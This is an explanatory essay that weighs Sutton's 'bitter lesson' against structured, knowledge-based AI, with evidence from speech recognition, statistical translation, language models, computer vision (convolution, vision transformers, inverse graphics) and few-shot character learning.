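The hidden Markov model is a generative model in the same sense as the burglar alarm program. It produces sounds when run forwards and infers the words behind them when run backwards. An engineer can look up what each state, pronunciation and probability means and correct any that are wrong.

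### Learned probabilities inside a human design

The probabilities were estimated from data, so experts did not have to supply them. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* (Makhoul and Schwartz, 1994) explains that training needs only recordings, transcripts, and a pronunciation dictionary. Starting from rough values, the training procedure estimates which state produced each moment of sound, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats this about five times. Nobody has to mark where one speech sound ends and the next begins. Training therefore takes a lot of computation and little human labour, as Sutton recommends.

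KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program* gives figures from a later slide by Jelinek. IBM's recogniser was 35% accurate with phonetic pronunciations and probabilities set by experts, and 75% accurate with the same kind of pronunciations and learned probabilities. When the researchers kept the learned probabilities but replaced the phonetic pronunciations with ordinary spelling, it was 43% accurate. KubeDojo warns that the slide does not set out the experimental conditions, so the figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that the recogniser needed both learning and phonetic knowledge, since removing either lowered accuracy by more than 30 points.

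In 1988, according to KubeDojo, Jelinek joked that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist. But his group's best results on that slide relied on phonetics, a branch of linguistics. The job the group had taken away from experts was setting the numbers.

By 1984, IBM's Tangora system could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary in roughly real time if the speaker paused between words. *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System* (1988) describes a version with 20,000 words that needed about 20 minutes of speech from each new user. Bahl, Brown and colleagues attribute much of its accuracy to hidden Markov models.

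DARPA started a new speech programme in 1984, and hidden Markov models soon outperformed the other approaches. Researchers measured progress by the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Makhoul and Schwartz report that the rate fell by a factor of five in five years. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system combined hidden Markov models with Harpy's style of network search. By 1996, laboratory systems could transcribe continuous speech from any speaker with error rates of 5% to 10%.

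Building more knowledge of speech into recognizers kept improving them during this period. People pronounce a speech sound differently depending on its neighbours, and giving each combination its own model roughly halved the error rate. Adding information about how the sound was changing halved it again, because a hidden Markov model makes poor use of that information on its own. Engineers also borrowed a frequency scale from studies of the inner ear.

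More data did not help as reliably. Quadrupling the training data halved the error rate on a set of simple naval queries, though Makhoul and Schwartz suspected that this was partly because the test sentences followed the same patterns as the training sentences. On a harder set, mostly people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, doubling the data brought no significant improvement. Makhoul and Schwartz thought that more complex models might make better use of the extra data. They expected progress to depend on better ways of putting knowledge of speech into mathematical models, which was a reasonable forecast given the previous ten years.

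### Neural networks replace the model in stages

Makhoul and Schwartz mention neural networks as a way to improve parts of a hidden Markov system. About 15 years later, with far more computation available, neural networks in those parts became the main source of progress. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft reported an experiment on recorded telephone conversations, which are much harder to transcribe than dictation. They kept the hidden Markov model but used a deep network to calculate how well each sound matched each state, which is what b represents in the formula above. The word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. They changed one component, as Stockfish's developers did when they replaced its evaluation and kept its search, so the cause of the gain is fairly clear.

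In a 2012 survey, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues reported that the older kind of system needed about 2,000 hours of recordings to reach an error rate of 18.6% on the same test, while the network had needed 309 hours. The older system had more human assumptions built in, but such assumptions reduce the amount of data a system needs only if they are approximately right. It assumed that the sounds belonging to each state followed a mixture of bell curves, which was mathematically convenient but described speech poorly.

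Researchers then removed the remaining stages. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, is a single network trained on 680,000 hours of recordings and their transcripts, mostly from the internet. It has no hidden Markov model or pronunciation dictionary, though its input still uses a frequency scale based on human hearing. In 2017, Microsoft had already reached an error rate of 5.1% on a standard set of telephone conversations, about the same as that of professional transcribers.

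Speech is a difficult case for advocates of well-founded AI. The hidden Markov model had much of what Russell asks for, including a precise probabilistic meaning, inspectable parts, and fast inference. It learned its probabilities from data, and dozens of laboratories worked on it for decades. Neural networks were still more accurate, and users switched to them even though nobody could explain them as well. This supports the objection's third premise, that a less capable alternative will not displace deep learning. However, a misheard word usually does little harm, and buyers had little reason to pay for a system they could understand.

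Russell could reply that hidden Markov models were too crude to represent structured AI as a whole. They assume that each moment of sound depends only on the current state, which is false because the mouth takes time to move between positions. A better model would describe the mouth, the speaker's accent and the room. But researchers knew this weakness, and Makhoul and Schwartz describe work in the early 1990s on models of whole segments of speech. Neural networks took over before anyone had made a richer structured model work better.

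### From hand-written grammars to language models

Early text-processing systems depended on linguists to write a dictionary, a grammar, and rules for converting sentences into a formal notation. IBM's speech group ran into the limits of this approach around 1978, when it moved from artificial sentences to real office correspondence and needed P(W), the probability of a word sequence, for ordinary English. Jelinek recalls that one of the group's linguists offered to "just make a little grammar" but never produced one. The group settled for trigrams, which predict each word from the previous two by counting three-word sequences in a large amount of text.

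Plain counts fail whenever someone says a sequence that is not in the training text, since the model gives it a probability of zero. IBM therefore mixed the frequencies f of three-word, two-word and one-word sequences:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

The weights λ add up to 1, and the group chose them using data. Suppose a three-word sequence never occurs in the training text, but its last word follows the middle one 2% of the time and makes up 0.1% of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimated probability of the last word given the first two is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.006.

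Trigrams contain almost no linguistics, and Jelinek's group felt sure that a model based on grammar would be better. The group commissioned the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of a large number of sentences, and insisted on quantity even if quality suffered somewhat. Adding the parts of speech of the preceding words did not improve on the trigram model's predictions. Grouping contexts with decision trees did, but Jelinek judged that this wasn't worth the complication once an enormous amount of text was available on the internet. This is a small example of what Sutton describes, because more data removed the need for a cleverer model that had given a modest gain.

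In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation from French:

Ê = the E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E)

The system treats the French text as if it were a garbled version of an English original. For *la maison bleue*, the translation model might give "the house blue" and "the blue house" equal probability, and the language model would then score the second higher. The group learned the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. No one in the group spoke French when they began. A reviewer who rejected their first paper in 1988 wrote, "The crude force of computers is not science." According to KubeDojo, one of 39 papers at the main conference on computational linguistics used statistical methods in 1990, and 48 of 62 did in 2003.

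Structured probabilistic models of text also flourished in those years. In 2003 David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published latent Dirichlet allocation, the best-known topic model. It assumes that each document has its own mixture of topics, such as 70% medicine and 30% law. To produce each word, the model picks a topic from the mixture and then a word from that topic. Inference runs this process backwards to discover topics in unlabelled documents. People can understand a topic by reading its most common words, so topic models are useful for surveying large collections. But the model ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". To extend it into a model that could hold a conversation, people would have had to work out and write down much more about language.

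Neural networks avoided this work. In 2016 Google began replacing its statistical translation system, which combined many separately built parts, with a single network. Human raters found about 60% fewer translation errors on average across several language pairs. Large language models, which followed, are not limited to one task. They do the job of P(W) in IBM's formula, and the term "language model" comes from IBM. However, they predict the next piece of text from thousands of preceding words, while a trigram model uses two. Counting doesn't work at that length because nearly every long passage is new, so the network has to learn regularities that carry over from one passage to another.

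| Part of the work | Hand-written systems | Statistical systems | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings and translations | People write a dictionary | Training on texts and their translations | Training on text |
| Grammar | People write rules | Counts of short word sequences, and sometimes sentences that people have annotated | Training on text |
| Formal notation for meaning | People design it | Usually none | None |
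| Division of the task into steps | People design it | People design it | None within the network |
| Main contribution of designers | Knowledge of language | The form of each statistical model | Network architecture, training objective and choice of data |

The two right-hand columns both depend heavily on text that people wrote, and some researchers think this dependence undermines the bitter lesson.

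### The training-data objection

Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen makes the fullest version of this argument in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026). Rogers notes that Sutton's essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system and leaves out the knowledge of the people who produced its training data. This omission is harmless in chess and Go, because programs can generate their own data. But someone has to write each text document, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Rogers concludes that scaling has made AI more dependent on handcrafted knowledge and given researchers less control over that knowledge.

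Rogers draws part of her evidence from AI companies, whose developers now adjust the mix of training data to improve scores on particular benchmarks. She compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. This works well for common patterns, but language also contains a huge number of rare ones. Developers don't know which of these their data covers, so they can only fix failures as they find them. Rogers doesn't think text written by models solves the problem either. In the slides for her conference talk, she argues that such text can teach a model the form of a summary or an answer, but that the facts have to keep coming from people.

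The obvious reply to Rogers is that language models learned this knowledge from data, and nobody built it in. Their designers didn't have to know how French forms its plurals, and to improve a model they needed more text and computation rather than more knowledge of grammar. The people who wrote the text were not trying to build an AI system and did not put their knowledge into a form chosen for one. This answers Rogers on the weak reading of the lesson, which is about methods in which researchers build in what they know.

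The reply is weaker against Sutton's closing advice. He wants AI agents that can make discoveries as people do, rather than agents with people's existing discoveries built in. A newly pretrained language model contains a great deal of what people have discovered. When Patel asked about this directly in the September 2025 interview, Sutton would not say outright that language models exemplify his lesson, and his reasons went beyond their use of human text. A language model learns to predict what a person would say, which Sutton distinguishes from predicting what will happen in the world. When it speaks to someone, nothing in its training setup defines the right thing to say, so it cannot learn from the outcome. Sutton thinks a system without a goal starts "in the wrong place".

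Patel replied that imitating people could give a system a good starting point. A system that already gets some answers right can learn from its successes and failures, and models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

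AlphaGo offers some support to both Patel and Sutton. It succeeded by starting from human games, as Patel's argument suggests, but its successor did better without them, as Sutton's suggests. For most of what language models do, however, nothing comparable to the rules of Go can replace human text. If Rogers is right about rare patterns, general methods should be weakest on subjects about which people have recorded little. Hand-written models have their best chance there, though they would take no less work to write.

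### Russell on scaling, and the results of 2026

Russell thinks the problem lies deeper than the supply of text. He discussed it on the *AI Futures* podcast in February 2026, before an international AI summit in India. *Stuart Russell: We're Still Several Major Breakthroughs Away from AGI* (2026), a written summary of the interview, quotes him as saying that the field is stuck in an impoverished paradigm and that "we've only been able to pretend those limits don't exist by scaling". He argued that when larger language models brought diminishing returns, the industry merely switched to scaling reasoning models, which use more computation to explore possible lines of reasoning before they answer. *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* (2026), a press report of remarks made before the same summit, quotes him as saying that he "never really bought into this scaling argument".

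Russell's technical reason is that training a neural network adjusts the strengths of connections in a circuit, and he considers circuits far less expressive than programs. A few lines of code can add numbers of any length, while a fixed circuit can only add numbers up to the length its designer allowed for. He connects this with the poor sample efficiency of current systems, which may need four or five billion examples to learn what a person learns from four or five.

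The argument applies less well to a whole AI system than to a single pass through its network. A reasoning model runs the same network repeatedly and reads its earlier notes each time, so it can repeat a step as often as a problem requires. It can also write and run programs. Russell may still be right that networks learn such procedures inefficiently, but we can't infer from that where their capability will stop.

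Later results count against the idea that progress had reached a wall. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Part of that rise may have come before Russell spoke, but the mathematical results came afterwards. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. This was more than from 1992 to 2025.

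The mathematics also bears on Rogers's claim that new content has to come from people. A proof of an open problem cannot have been in the training text. People supplied the problems and most of the background, but the models supplied the missing argument, and a computer or a human expert could check it. Mathematics resembles Go in that results can be checked, which is consistent with Sutton's view that mathematics is a special case. Freelance work is harder to explain this way because it includes many projects whose quality only a person can judge.

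Neither the index nor the count of problems measures how much data the models needed, so none of this contradicts what Russell said about sample efficiency. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from scale, because the models of late 2026 differ from those of 2025 in their training methods as well as in how much computation they use. Companies now put a lot of effort into reinforcement learning after pretraining, often on tasks whose answers a program can check. Rogers cites the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever for the view that this stage takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining does, because people have to design the tasks.

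To separate the two contributions, a company would have to train one model with the 2025 methods and the 2026 computation, and another with the 2026 methods and the 2025 computation. No such comparison appears to be public for these models. If new training methods explain most of the gain, Russell was right that making language models bigger would not be enough. But the reinforcement learning that companies added is a general method, and it improved the same kind of network that Russell wanted to replace.

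## Computer vision

Of the four fields in Sutton's essay, vision has the most thorough tests of a single piece of built-in knowledge, convolution, which assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Researchers have trained networks with and without it on datasets ranging from about a million images to several billion. Vision also has a serious structured alternative to deep learning, in which a program generates three-dimensional scenes and inference recovers the scene behind a photograph.

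### Designed features and AlexNet

Until 2012 the best recognition systems used features that people had designed, and learned only how to combine them. In 1999 David Lowe published SIFT, a procedure that finds distinctive spots in an image and describes the surroundings of each with 128 numbers. The numbers measure how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions within each of 16 small squares. SIFT first rotates and rescales the surroundings to a standard orientation and size, so the numbers stay roughly the same if the photographer tilts the camera or steps back.

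Part-based models added more structure. The deformable part model, the leading object detector of about 2010, treats a bicycle as an overall shape plus several parts attached by springs. It scores a possible location as

match of the whole + sum over parts of (match of the part − cost of moving it from its usual place)

Training determined the details of each part and the stiffness of the springs, but people chose the features, the number of parts and how the springs connected them. When a detection was wrong, an engineer could see what each part had matched.

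Both approaches soon lost to learned features. In the 2012 ImageNet challenge, programs had five guesses to identify which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph showed. AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, was wrong on 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used designed features. AlexNet had learned its features from 1.2 million labelled photographs in less than a week on two graphics processors. By 2015 the winning network's error rate was 3.6%.

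Part-based models remained competitive slightly longer in detection, where a program also has to draw a box around each object. In 2014 Ross Girshick and colleagues published R-CNN, a detector built on a convolutional network. On a standard test it scored 58.5 out of 100, against 33.7 for the deformable part model. Girshick had helped design the part model, so the comparison was probably fair to it.

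### What convolution assumes

AlexNet still had knowledge of images built in, because its convolutional layers apply the same small filters everywhere. A very simple filter subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of the pixel to its right, which picks out edges:

```
pixels   0  0  5  5  5  5     filter output   0  5  0  0  0
pixels   0  0  0  0  5  5     filter output   0  0  0  5  0
```

A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in an image, so when an edge moves two pixels to the right, the filter's output does too. The network therefore needs to learn what an edge looks like only once. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels of a colour image has 27 adjustable numbers. If every pixel instead had a separate connection to every output, a single filter's map of a 224-by-224 image would require about 7.6 billion numbers, and the network would have to learn about edges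 in the top left corner separately from edges in the bottom right.

A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks responded with *A Better Lesson*, which gave convolution as its first counterexample. Brooks wrote that deep learning's most celebrated success was image labelling, and that people had designed the networks to handle objects appearing anywhere in the frame. He argued that making a network learn this for itself would increase the computation needed for training by "many orders of magnitude".

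Brooks argued that deep learning still needs human knowledge and only changes where people supply it. Someone has to design an architecture for each problem, and someone has to collect and label the images, which Brooks considered just as much a way of building knowledge in. He gave the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign. People avoid this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's real colour under different lighting. Brooks thought building that ability in directly would be no less honest than hoping labelled images would teach it.

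He concluded that researchers should compare everything each solution requires, including human ingenuity, money and energy. He noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

### Transformers without convolution

The next year, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google tested Brooks's first point in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They took the transformer, the kind of network used for language, and changed it as little as possible. Their vision transformer cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each patch like a word in a sentence. A 224-by-224 image becomes 196 patches. The network can combine information from any two patches, starting in the first layer.

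Apart from the division into patches, the network starts with almost no information about the layout of an image, so it must learn which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it had done so after training, when the numbers it used to represent position were similar for nearby patches and for patches in the same row or column.

When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues then trained both on random subsets of JFT, Google's private collection of 303 million labelled images. With 9 million images, a small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that needed about as much computation, but with 90 million it did better. On the full collection, transformers reached the same accuracy as convolutional networks with a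 quarter to half of the computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

That conclusion was too strong. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that, after pretraining on a large dataset, well-designed convolutional networks did at least as well as similarly sized transformers of a newer type that had some locality built back in. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind pretrained NFNet, a purely convolutional network, on about 4 billion images, using about 110,000 hours of computation on Google's chips. It reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet. They estimated that a transformer with 90.2% accuracy would have needed about 120,000 hours on the same chips. However, their network had been optimised for those chips and would lose some of its advantage on other hardware.

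Built-in knowledge still helped when data was scarcer. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with a transformer and matched the best result of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, whose network was 2.3 times as large and had learned from 23 times as many images. Better labels may explain some of this efficiency, since the labels in JFT, the larger dataset, are noisy.

| Network | Convolution? | Images used in pretraining | ImageNet error with one guess |
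|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet, no extra data | Yes | None | 13.2% |
| CoAtNet | Partly | About 13 million | 11.44% |
| ResNet | Yes | 303 million | 12.46% |
| Vision transformer, 2020 | No | 303 million | 11.45% |
| Larger vision transformer | No | About 3 billion | 9.8% |
| NFNet | Yes | About 4 billion | 9.6% |

Convolution reduces the amount of data a network needs. This benefit gradually disappears, but convolution doesn't seem to hold the network back. KataGo's Go-specific inputs followed a similar pattern. SIFT did hold recognition back, because it discarded everything about an image that its 128 numbers could not represent. A good rule for telling the two cases apart, from a commenter on Brooks's post, is that useful knowledge "constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions". Objects can appear anywhere in a photograph, just as a molecule's energy is the same whichever way it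 is turned, so a network that assumes this loses very little.

### What is left of Brooks's argument

The transformer results contradict Brooks's first point as he put it, because learning about position from scratch did not increase training compute by orders of magnitude. With enough images, it took less compute than convolution in the 2020 comparison and about the same amount in the 2023 one.

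His point about architecture has also weakened. Smith and colleagues found that two very different designs reached nearly the same accuracy when trained with the same amount of computation, and concluded that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson". Their only requirements are that a network can represent complicated functions and that training signals pass through it reliably. Meeting these requirements takes expertise in networks, but very little of it concerns vision.

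Brooks was closer to the truth about data. A transformer without convolution needed tens of millions more labelled images to outperform convolutional networks. However, Google generated most of JFT's labels automatically, from signals such as the text of web pages. People had already written those pages for other reasons, so labelling the images took little extra human work.

Brooks's advice to count the total cost is sound, and Sutton does not answer it in his essay. For a hospital with 5,000 scans and no suitable pretrained network, convolution is probably the better choice. But the cost of a network has to be spread over every task it is used for. A vision transformer pretrained on 303 million images can be adapted to a new task with a few thousand examples, so its users share the cost of pretraining. Brooks could reasonably leave this out in 2019, when he wrote that each problem needed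 its own network.

### Vision as inverse graphics

The two sides of the dispute about convolution, ResNets and vision transformers, are both general networks, and neither describes the world in terms that people can inspect. The structured alternative, inverse graphics, applies Russell's recipe to images. A computer graphics program draws a picture from a description of a scene. Inference works backwards from the picture, searching for the scene that would have produced it.

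3DP3, which Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2021) describe in *3DP3*, is a probabilistic program of this kind from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It works on images from a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point as well as its colour. In plain words the program reads:

```
choose a type for each object in the scene
for each object
    either   place it anywhere, facing any way
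    or       rest one of its faces against a face of another object
draw the depth image that a camera would record
scatter the measured points around the drawn ones, with some stray points
```

The program represents an object's shape as a grid of small cubes, each filled or empty, and learns it from five depth images of that object. The last line of the program gives each measured point this probability density:

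C / (volume of the scene) + (1 − C) × (share of drawn points within distance r) / (volume of a ball of radius r)

C is the chance that a measurement is a stray. If the program has guessed the scene correctly, most measured points are close to drawn points, so the second term is large. The first term prevents one stray measurement from ruling out a good guess.

The task is to find each object's position and orientation, given the number and types of objects in the image. Inference takes three steps:

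1. On real images, a neural network called DenseFusion provides a first guess for each object.
2. The program makes small random changes to the guesses, redraws the scene, and accepts or rejects each change according to the fit. This is Markov chain Monte Carlo.
3. It also tries changing which object rests on which. For five objects there are 1,296 possible arrangements.

Gothoskar and colleagues tested 3DP3 on 2,949 real images of 21 household objects. They counted an estimate as correct if it placed the object's surface within half a centimetre of its true position on average. 3DP3 was more accurate than DenseFusion for 17 objects, equally accurate for one and less accurate for three. It placed a bowl correctly in 93% of images, compared with 50% for DenseFusion, and a tuna can in 81%, compared with 91%. When the researchers allowed an error of two centimetres, the two methods were almost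 equally accurate. The structured model therefore mainly refined answers that the network had already got roughly right, although it also corrected some large errors.

A second test used 2,000 computer-generated images of harder scenes, and here 3DP3 did not start from DenseFusion's guesses. These are averages over the five objects reported, again with a limit of half a centimetre:

| Scene | 3DP3 | 3DP3 without contact between objects | DenseFusion | Robust6D, another network |
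|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object on a table | 84% | 76% | 29% | 1% |
| Two objects stacked | 66% | 55% | 23% | 1% |
| Object partly outside the picture | 50% | 50% | 4% | 0% |
| Object partly hidden by another | 37% | 26% | 25% | 1% |

The second column shows the effect of giving the program one piece of human knowledge, that objects often rest flat against each other. This added 7 to 11 points in three kinds of scene and nothing in the fourth.

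3DP3 is evidence for structured models, because it mostly succeeded in unfamiliar conditions where two good networks failed. But the researchers designed the test scenes around the viewpoints, contact and occlusion that their model was meant to handle. 3DP3 also ran about 20 times slower than DenseFusion, and it worked only with objects whose shapes it had already learned from images of each object by itself.

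### GenMatter and its neural inputs

*GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, extends the approach to moving objects of unknown shape. It models the world as particles, small blobs of matter, grouped into clusters. Each cluster shifts and rotates as a solid object would, but its particles can deviate somewhat from that motion, so the model can also handle a running animal. Inference determines which particles move together. The central program needs no training and takes up a few kilobytes.

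In the first of GenMatter's three tests, 150 people watched patterns of moving dots and judged whether two marked dots belonged to the same object. GenMatter's answers accounted for 86% of the variation in people's accuracy across the 27 patterns, while those of FlowSAM, a neural network for separating moving objects, accounted for 4%. GenMatter also made errors on the same patterns as people. When an object slid slowly, 84% of people and 88% of GenMatter's runs wrongly grouped it with the background.

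The second test used 140 short videos of rotating objects with the same texture as their background. Li and colleagues scored the overlap between the region each system picked out and the true object, with 1 meaning a perfect match. GenMatter scored 0.72, FlowSAM 0.67 and a third system, SegAnyMo, 0.26.

In the third test, on ordinary videos, GenMatter scored 0.79 and CoTracker3, a network trained to track points, scored 0.78, a difference well within the margin of error. GenMatter relied here on four pretrained networks, which estimated each pixel's motion and distance, described its appearance, and proposed an initial grouping. It needed none of them in the dot experiment, where its advantage was largest.

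GenMatter can match a specialised network on ordinary video without training for that task, but only after general networks have converted the pixels into a form that a structured model can use. Those networks learned their knowledge of appearance, and it is doubtful that anyone could have written it by hand.

### Search with a learned model of the world

*Infer3D* (Kiruga, Hamilton and colleagues, November 2026) offers the comparison that best separates the two ideas in inverse graphics, structure and search. It reconstructs an object in three dimensions from one photograph. The usual networks do this in a single pass. Infer3D starts with 600 guesses about the object and the camera, draws what each would look like, adjusts them to fit the photograph, and repeatedly discards the worst. People supplied the model of the camera and the drawing procedure, but the model of what objects look like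 is a neural network.

On photographs of fire hydrants from familiar angles, the single-pass network Splatter Image scored 21.5 decibels, slightly better than Infer3D's 20.6. (The score measures how closely the reconstruction matches other views of the object, and an increase of 3 decibels means about half the squared error.) From unusual angles, Infer3D scored 18.5 and Splatter Image 15.7. Infer3D had an advantage in that comparison because its search also used the true distance to each point, but without that information it still led clearly, with 17.5. On images distorted by a fisheye lens, Infer3D scored 23.3 and a single-pass network scored 16.3.

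The search takes nearly three minutes per image. Kiruga and colleagues reduce the average time by running the search only when a quick check suggests that the image is unfamiliar. If one image in ten is unfamiliar, the average falls to 19 seconds.

| System | What people wrote | What neural networks contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 3DP3 | Shapes made of cubes, contact between objects, drawing of depth images | First guesses on real images |
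| GenMatter | Particles, clusters and how they move | Motion, distance, appearance and initial grouping, on ordinary video |
| Infer3D | Camera and drawing procedure | The model of objects and their shapes |

From 3DP3 to Infer3D, people build less and less knowledge into the systems, until they supply little except how cameras work. Infer3D is still robust, which suggests that much of the robustness comes from checking each guess against the image rather than from a hand-written account of objects. This supports inverse graphics but is awkward for Russell, because a system that searches with a learned model uses the two methods Sutton recommends, and people can inspect its camera settings much more easily than what it has learned about fire hydrants.

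### Learned geometry

Built-in knowledge should work well for 3D reconstruction from several photographs, because the geometry of cameras is exact and has been in textbooks for decades. The standard method finds matching points in the photographs, then adjusts the estimated camera parameters and 3D points until they agree with all the images, a step called bundle adjustment.

*VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford and Meta, replaced most of the hand-designed geometric pipeline for 3D reconstruction with a neural network. The network is a nearly standard transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on public image collections with known 3D structure. Its only task-specific feature is that it alternates between looking within each image and looking across all of them. Given up to hundreds of photographs, it estimates camera parameters, distances and 3D points in seconds,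 often more accurately than methods that include slow geometric adjustment.

Geometry was still useful. Adding bundle adjustment after the network improved the results further, and calculating 3D points from the network's camera and distance estimates was more accurate than having the network predict them directly. Older geometric software had also produced some of the training data, much as Stockfish's hand-written evaluation probably helped to train its replacement.

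Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, then compared VGGT with people. Each trial showed two views of one object and one view of another, and the task was to pick the odd one out. Some objects were chairs or cars, and others were novel abstract shapes. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials. VGGT had not been trained on the task, so the researchers gave it the images in pairs and used its own confidence in its distance estimates to get an answer. They chose the image whose pairings produced the lowest confidence.

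On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that could be due to chance. DINOv2, which learned from single images and serves as VGGT's first stage, scored 28.5. VGGT was less confident on the trials that people found harder, and it needed more of its layers on the trials that took people longer.

These results are evidence against the view that a system needs built-in concepts of objects to perceive shape as well as people do, but weaker evidence than the averages suggest. Bonnen and colleagues tested four networks trained on multiple views, and only VGGT reached human accuracy, so this kind of training isn't sufficient by itself. VGGT's training also included exact distances and camera positions, which children don't receive. The study didn't test an inverse graphics system, so it doesn't show whether one would have done as well.

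### What vision models still get wrong

The large general-purpose models that most people use are weaker at vision than these specialised results suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Faulty visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test with 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses in tasks that people find easy.

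A language model classified the errors behind the 73% figure, though a second one arrived at 72%. Questions with images made up 58% of the exam, so a majority of errors would involve images even if models were equally good at everything. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try, while individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. A clearer sign of a weakness is that, in the wider pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and procedures, while the models did the opposite.

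Giving a model more time to reason hardly helps it with vision. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the share of question groups it answered with complete consistency fell by 42 points in mathematics and procedures, but by only 3 in vision. Presumably a model that has misread a picture mostly goes on reasoning from the misreading. Inverse graphics instead uses extra computation to check every guess against the image. Infer3D scored 17.0 decibels on the unusual views of hydrants after 100 steps of search, and 18.5 after the full search.

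This may be the best opportunity for structured models in vision, but they would have to improve a great deal to take it. Partly hidden objects repeatedly cause errors in the exam, and 3DP3 also did worst on them. Meanwhile, general models are improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra was completely consistent on 74% of the vision groups and GPT-6.2 Astra on 90%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 31% to 62% between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

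## Learning from very few examples

Convolution helped vision networks most when training images were scarce. If that holds more widely, structured models should be strongest when there are only a few examples to learn from. Two experiments are good evidence that they can be. One program learned a new handwritten character from a single drawing, and another system learned simple video games in 10,000 steps. Both beat good neural networks of their time, but the networks started with much less knowledge.

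### A handwritten character as a program

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum introduced Bayesian program learning (BPL) in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). They also collected its dataset, Omniglot, by having people draw 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets on a web page. Twenty people drew each character, and the page recorded their pen movements as well as the finished image.

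BPL represents a character as a probabilistic program for drawing it. In plain words:

```
to invent a character
    choose the number of strokes
    for each stroke
        choose a series of pen movements, each depending on the last
        choose where the stroke starts
            independently of earlier strokes     34%
            at the start of an earlier stroke     5%
            at the end of an earlier stroke      11%
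            somewhere along an earlier stroke    50%

to draw it once
    vary the shape, size and position of each movement a little
    stretch and shift the whole drawing
    lay ink along the pen's path, blur it and flip some pixels
```

A stroke starts when the pen touches down and ends when it lifts, and brief pauses divide it into movements. A capital T could be a horizontal stroke and a vertical one that starts partway along it. The first half of the program defines what makes a character a T, and the second half accounts for the differences between one person's T and another's.

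People wrote this outline, deciding that characters consist of strokes, that a movement is a smooth curve with five control points, and that strokes can connect in four ways. They also decided how ink spreads. The numbers came from 30 "background" alphabets, none of which appear in the tests. Lake and colleagues cut the recorded drawings into about 55,000 movements and grouped these into 1,250 standard ones. They counted how often one movement follows another and where people put the pen down first, which is usually near the top left. To learn how much drawings of the same character vary, they fitted programs to some background drawings and refitted them to others. Hidden Markov models for speech also combine a form designed by people with probabilities learned in training.

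### Parsing one drawing and scoring another

To learn a new character, BPL has to work back from one image to the strokes that probably produced it. This takes three steps:

1. It thins the lines to a width of one pixel, which leaves a skeleton of lines and junctions.
2. An imaginary pen wanders over the skeleton at random until it has covered every line. At a junction, the probability of turning by θ degrees is proportional to exp(−λθ), so the pen prefers to go straight on. Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees and retracing a line as one of 90.
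3. After up to 150 such walks, BPL divides the strokes into movements and scores each result by how probable the drawing program makes it. It keeps the five best and adjusts their curves to fit the original image.

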